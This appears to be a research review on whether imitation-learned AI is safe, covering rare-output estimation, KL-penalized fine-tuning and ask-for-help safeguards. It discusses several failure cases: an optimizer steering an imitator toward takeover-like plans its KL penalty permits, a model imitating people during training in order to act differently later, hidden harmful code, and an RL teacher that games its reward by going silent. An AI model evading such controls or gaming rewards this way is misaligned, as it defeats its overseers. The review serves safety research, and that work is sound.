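Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small networks with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using 65,536 runs of the model, and checked them against about 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input, which was made of randomly chosen tokens. The experiment therefore measures how often random input leads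 to a particular output, not how often an imitator continuing human text produces behavior no human demonstrated.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same setup and note that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because its search never finds an input that triggers them. Such an estimate, like 10,000 tests in which the event never occurs, is not evidence that the event cannot happen. A method that extrapolates from the network's internal activations avoids these zeros but tends to overestimate.

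*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) contains the measurement closest to this report's subject. It studies TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained only to imitate simple children's stories. Other language models wrote those stories, so the demonstrators are not human. The paper measures how often the model continues a story about a rhinoceros with text that is very hard to read, as scored by an index based on word and sentence length.

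They first drew about 4 million continuations of 100 tokens each by ordinary sampling. All stayed within the range of readability found in the training stories. For this opening, the rate of continuations beyond that range is therefore probably below one in a million, though a billion replies a day could still include hundreds of them.

They then used a method that repeatedly replaces the end of a text with a newly generated ending and tends to keep changes that make the text harder to read. Like importance sampling, it corrects for this bias afterward. With about the same number of generated tokens, it reached text far outside the range of the training stories and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary sampling could detect.

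Many of these extreme continuations were repetitive. In one, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" later repeats more than fifty times in a row. Dorman and colleagues write that such text "would never be produced by a human", although a person might type it as a joke. The model gives this text a high probability for its length.

In the rhinoceros story, the steps outside the training distribution are correlated. The first few repetitions are unlikely, but each one makes the next more likely, so fifty are not much rarer than a handful. Dorman and colleagues attribute the model's unusually heavy tails to this kind of dependence between tokens. In this small model, an odd beginning leads to a loop rather than a coherent plan. A larger model can keep a story or an argument consistent for much longer, so it could behave differently after an odd beginning.

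None of these studies estimates how often a base model trained on human text produces a coherent plan that no person would carry out. Dorman and colleagues generated about a billion tokens for their estimates, roughly what Google's models process in one second, so computation is not the main obstacle. The harder problem is that their method needs a score to direct the search. A simple formula can score readability, but no one has a reliable test for whether any person would ever act in a certain way. The test would also have to be extremely accurate. If the true rate were one in a billion and the test wrongly flagged one in a million ordinary replies, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

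## Whether an inexact imitator is still safe, and what optimization does to its tail

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation on both counts, and an advanced imitator should imitate well. This argument doesn't depend on measuring how often an imitator produces inhuman plans.

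### What a good imitation rules out

The argument works well against an imitator that often seeks control. Suppose an imitator seeks control in a fraction ε of its runs and otherwise copies people perfectly. An ideal observer who sees one run, equally likely to come from a person or the imitator, correctly identifies its source with probability (1 + ε)/2. If ε is one half, the observer is right 75% of the time. If ε is one in a million, the forward KL is a millionth of a nat and the observer is right 50.00005% of the time. A run that ended in a takeover would identify the imitator at once, but almost every earlier test would have found nothing. Being hard to distinguish from people on average limits how often an imitator deviates from them, but not what it does when it deviates.

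Cohen and Hutter's conclusion could still be right, because a takeover requires many competent steps, and independent errors almost never produce a long plan. The danger is real only if something in the model coordinates the steps.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggests that because people make many decisions by planning, a flexible model trained on those decisions should learn something close to human planning, but not identical to it. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner might seek power as a means to its goals. Krueger is unsure how much this matters and notes that the errors in imitation may be harmless.

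Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all of the data, and that a model that acts like a person in most contexts but plans optimally in a few special ones is more cumbersome than one that acts like a person throughout. They add that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success, and that an advanced learner will adopt a slightly different model if it fits better. The learner can only make that change if recorded behavior distinguishes the two models. If planners with and without a time limit choose the same actions in every recorded situation, they have the same forward KL, so log loss does not distinguish them. The reply is therefore strongest for everyday decisions, where the records show many people stopping well short of the optimum.

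Log loss also can't rule out a model that imitates people during training in order to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter think such a model is unlikely to survive training. During training, the part that decides whether to imitate always makes the same decision, so training should put those parameters to better use. They say this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

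In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter called Matthew agrees that imitation is probably safe but objects that people have been unable to take control of humanity, rather than choosing not to. He says there is therefore "zero data" on what they would do with that much power. The forward KL averages over situations that people meet, so it gives no weight to one in which someone could take over, and an imitator with a forward KL of zero could do anything there.

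Another commenter answered that extra wealth brings diminishing benefits, so few people would seek that much power, and a good imitator would share their attitude. Matthew would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want to get 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. If that is right, an exact copy of a randomly chosen person would also be dangerous with enough power. Matthew expects imitators to be safe because they will not be that powerful.

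### How the guarantee fades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised the problem of inexact copies in a discussion of Christiano's amplification proposal. Under that proposal, many copies of a model that imitates a person work together on tasks too hard for one copy. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole group and repeat the process.

Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation would be as trustworthy as the person imitated. When a model is trained on results, a test can show that its program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer would avoid this problem because it would not add code to do that.

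For an inexact copy, Yudkowsky thinks that the guarantee depends on the kind of inexactness:

- If the copy's outputs are only numerically close to the person's, a clever adversary could quickly exploit the small differences.
- If the copy is exactly like the person but slightly less intelligent, most of the guarantee survives.
- If the copy only has to convince a human judge that it is the person, there is no protection against anything the judge can't detect.

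Forward KL doesn't fit any of these cases. It doesn't depend on a judge, so if the programmers never hid a transmitter in their programs, it would be infinite for a model that hid one in every program, even if no reader could find it. But it would barely increase if the model hid one in only one program in a million. It also can't show that a copy is merely less intelligent, because it doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from harmful ones.

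Yudkowsky estimated how much human data it would take to expose a dishonest predictor that reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful messages. Each comparison with a real person's output adds only a millionth of a nat of evidence against it. After 7 million comparisons, the odds against it are about 1,000 to 1. With a million candidate predictors, some dishonest ones would pass that test by chance, so Yudkowsky's estimate rises to 14 million comparisons. Each comparison uses one day of a person's thinking, so the total is about 38,000 years of work. Christiano guessed that a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad predictor.

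Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that perfect imitation is implausible. Yudkowsky remarks that building a Go program that a scholar couldn't distinguish from the historical master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. Christiano therefore wants imitators whose errors make them less competent without making them pursue harmful goals. His plan has two safeguards. First, a more capable overseer with access to the imitator's internal reasoning checks its actions for harmful side effects. Second, researchers search for situations in which the imitator would behave badly, or for proof that there are none. Christiano called both hard problems and said that the approach would largely fail if either proved impossible.

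### Scoring the features that matter

Developers could also change the measure of distance. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) proposes scoring imitators mainly on the aspects of behavior that people care about. For example, if a person answers a question with a number, a model could predict the mean and variance of the answers, then draw from a Gaussian with those values. This method can fail even when both predictions are perfect. The single Gaussian fitted to two peaks earlier matches the demonstrator's mean and variance exactly, yet many of its draws fall in the gap between the peaks.

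Taylor also suggests adding scoring rules together. The sum of two proper scoring rules is proper, so an exact copy still gets the best possible expected score. If no available model is exact, the weights on the rules determine which errors remain after training. In the first clerk example, Model A shreds 10% of letters, and Model B shreds none but hardly ever files. Suppose we add a penalty to the log loss equal to λ times the squared error in the share of letters shredded. The penalty is 0.01λ for Model A and zero for Model B. Model A's log loss is 1.986 nats lower, so training switches to Model B once λ exceeds about 199. This removes the shredding but also almost all the filing, and it works only because someone knew to penalize shredding.

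Another version infers a reward function that would explain a person's actions and imitates the person by running a somewhat random optimizer of that function. Taylor says it is unclear how safe selective scoring is, because an AI that doesn't do a task the way a human would may be acting dangerously. The hope is that the flaws in a bad model of the person, such as this optimizer, do not lead to extreme solutions.

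### An optimizer that stays close to the imitator

Many systems are optimized even without selective scoring. After training a language model to imitate text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward never captures exactly what the developers want, so they often add a penalty for moving away from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this penalty keeps the optimized model, called the policy, behaving much like the people the imitator copied.

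The penalty is a reverse KL, KL(policy||imitator). If developers could measure it against the human distribution, keeping it finite would rule out everything people never do. But they only have the imitator, which maximum likelihood trains to make the forward KL, KL(human||imitator), small.

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that these two conditions together don't guarantee a small KL(policy||clerk). Suppose the clerk never shreds letters, the imitator shreds one in 1,000, and the policy is identical to the imitator. The forward KL from clerk to imitator is 0.001 nats and the penalty is zero, but KL(policy||clerk) is infinite.

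In that example the policy is no worse than the imitator. Optimization can make it much worse. If some behavior has probability r under the imitator, a policy can produce it every time with a KL of ln(1/r), by acting as the imitator does in the cases where the behavior occurs. For behavior that people never show, the costs compare as follows:

| Probability under the imitator | Forward KL it adds to the imitator (nats) | KL from the imitator if a policy always does it (nats) |
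|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 485 million | 0.000000002 | 20.0 |

A policy does not have to go all the way. Raising a one-in-a-million behavior to 10% takes only about 1.1 nats.

As with plain sampling, the result depends on whether the steps of a plan are correlated. The fifty-step plan from the previous section would require a KL divergence of 230 nats if its steps were independent, but only 5.1 nats if the first step made the rest likely. A KL limit is therefore good at preventing long sequences of unrelated strange actions, but poor at preventing a strange plan that the imitator would continue after taking the first step.

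### Why a careful imitator leaves room for strange plans

Cohen and colleagues then ask how much probability an ideal learner would leave for such plans. Their imitator assigns every computable model of the human an initial weight of 2^−n, where n is the model's length in bits. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the human, and it predicts with the weighted average of the models' predictions. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can carry it out exactly.

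Suppose this learner has watched the clerk handle a million letters, none of them on green paper. One of its models predicts that the clerk will treat all letters alike. Another predicts the same until the first green letter, after which it predicts that the clerk will shred everything. If the second model's program is 20 bits longer, that model starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Both have made the same predictions so far, so the ratio is still one in a million, and it would be the same after a billion letters if none were green.

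When a green letter arrives, an optimizer whose reward favors shredding can start shredding. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most 20 bits (13.9 nats), however many letters follow. Each shredded letter raises the weight of the model that predicted shredding, so the imitator soon assigns a higher probability to further shredding.

Theorem 1 generalizes this. Let E be any event that has just happened for the first time. Take each model of the human and alter it so that, after E, it searches for a plan that scores above a chosen value v and follows it. The alteration lengthens the program by at most

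Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

bits, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the function the optimizer maximizes, and d is a fixed amount of code for the search. The third term covers a number that the search needs, v times the imitator's probability for the history so far. The altered models together have at least a share of 2 to the power of −Δ of the total weight, so the high-scoring plan has a KL of at most Δ bits from the imitator. The bound doesn't depend on how decent the human is or how long the plan lasts.

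More data helps only by making new events rarer or more complicated. By Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Δ matters a great deal in practice, but the paper doesn't estimate it. If Δ were 500 bits, the plan would take up to 347 nats of KL. A total KL limit of 20 nats could then prevent the plan, but a limit of 0.001 nats per token would permit 347 nats after about 350,000 tokens. The argument also assumes that plans with nearly the highest possible reward are harmful, which depends on the reward.

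In Theorem 1, the strange plan keeps its probability because the learner has observed nothing that rules it out. The model class contains the human, so limited capacity is not the cause. Birthdays that never appear in a corpus pose the same kind of problem. A real network is not an ideal Bayesian learner, so it may give such plans more or less probability than the theorem implies.

Replacing KL with another distance can make things worse. Under a limit on total variation distance, a policy can move a fixed amount of probability to any action, including actions that people never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this limit, only the actions that maximize expected reward gain probability, even if the imitation is perfect.

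### A teacher that stops talking

To test parts of this argument, Cohen and colleagues had an agent write a teacher's side of a 256-token conversation while Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, according to how positive an automatic classifier judged it. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the agent's design kept its total KL from Mixtral over each conversation within a fixed budget.

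The researchers trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that many of them fit into a conversation. Most of the KL came at the start, when the agent switched to silence. After a few empty turns, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL. The 10-nat agents used nearly all of their budget on the same switch, but they could not make every reply empty.

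If a policy always behaves in a certain way and people do so in a fraction r of conversations, its KL divergence from the human distribution is at least ln(1/r), as in the table above. This bound is below 10 nats only if r is above about 1 in 22,026 (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 conversations collected for training would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to statements like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the text, although it was within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

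That inference relies on a guess about human conversations rather than a count. Internet transcripts may also contain runs of empty turns because of formatting errors. The inference is strongest if nearly all of the agent's conversations show the behavior. If only half did, people would have to show it in fewer than about one in 2 billion conversations for the agent to be more than 10 nats away.

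A language model comparing transcripts preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. When conversations were longer but the total KL budget was the same, the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents, even though the KL per token fell. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total KL rather than the KL per token.

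The experiment shows an optimizer redirecting an imitator to a simple behavior that the imitator would rarely have produced by itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm that the highest-reward plans are generally simple. The experiment also can't show why Mixtral gave silence as much probability as it did, since ignorance, limited capacity and the tendency of language models to continue repetition could all have contributed.

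In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, because strange conversations probably have strange summaries. The reader noted that a penalty relative to the true human distribution would cover summaries automatically.

### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more cautious one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). To choose a set of plausible models of the human, this imitator ranks all models by their current weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than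 one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to act.

Suppose a clerk answers 60% of letters and files 40%. The set contains a correct model of the clerk and Model A, which answers 54%, files 36% and shreds 10%. The cautious imitator answers 54%, files 36%, shreds none and asks about the remaining 10%. When the first green letter arrives, one model in the set may predict the usual behavior while another predicts that the clerk will certainly shred it. Every action then has a minimum probability of zero across the models, so the imitator always asks. The clerk's response rules out the model that predicted shredding.

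As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. Any policy's KL from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL from the human, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. A policy with finite KL from the imitator also never does anything the human would never do. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight.

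Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite expected sum. They illustrate the method with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent, and α is 10⁻¹⁴, so the true model drops out of the set with a probability of at most about 5 in a billion. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests. In 20 runs, no client quit after noticing a difference. The proven limit on the sum of cubes is about 10⁵⁰ in this example, which is too large to be useful for estimating how often a real system would ask.

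The guarantee is also weak for events that the human would cause with small but nonzero probability, because the bound on the imitator's probability of causing them falls only about as fast as the cube of a logarithm.

The method is also intractable for large model classes, and it requires someone to choose α without knowing w and a human to be available. It assumes that the model class contains the human, which is false when capacity is limited. In the panel example, the one-dimensional softmax gives "maybe" a probability of one third after enough data. If every plausible model gives it one third, their minimum is also one third. The method therefore addresses ignorance but not capacity error. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best model in the class gave bad events a low probability, but they have not proved it.

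Keeping a system's behavior close to human behavior also limits what it can achieve. A reader in the discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Curing malaria, for instance, might require steps no person would take. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance, and they aim for a system that is "decently" superhuman and not catastrophic.

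### Follow-ups that ask or abstain

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the requirement that the agent stay close to an imitator and let an optimizer act alone most of the time. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. When something happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow. If its expected future reward drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor acts instead. The open-mindedness that allowed strange plans in Theorem 1 here makes the agent hand over control.

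They prove that the optimizer will never be the first to trigger an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least about 10³⁰, even if C is zero. Their upper bound on the number of times the agent hands over control for safety grows in proportion to L, so broad protection could mean many interruptions. The ideal agent is not computable, it avoids good new events as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor without the safeguard.

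Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking for help increasingly rarely, even when some mistakes are permanent. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations vary. With ten dimensions and constants ignored, a million steps would only about halve the bound on the average shortfall per step. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale, and instead studies agents that abstain from acting in unfamiliar situations.

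*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that current language models can run. The method draws a response from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. After R rejected responses, it abstains. In its strictest form, the chance of acceptance is the lowest probability that any model gives the response, divided by the average probability across all the models. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times that of the safest model, so the method does not require an exact model of a human.

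The method requires the models to overlap, and even harmless language models may overlap very little. With an overlap of 1%, the strictest form would abstain 90% of the time at R = 10. Reducing that to 50% would take R = 69, which also raises the limit on risk to 69 times the safest model's risk. Cui, Fu and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, found that the method relies on frequent abstention and becomes highly vulnerable when someone maliciously manipulates the unsafe models. It also offers no protection against a fault that all the models share, and models with the same capacity limits, trained on the same human text, could easily share one.
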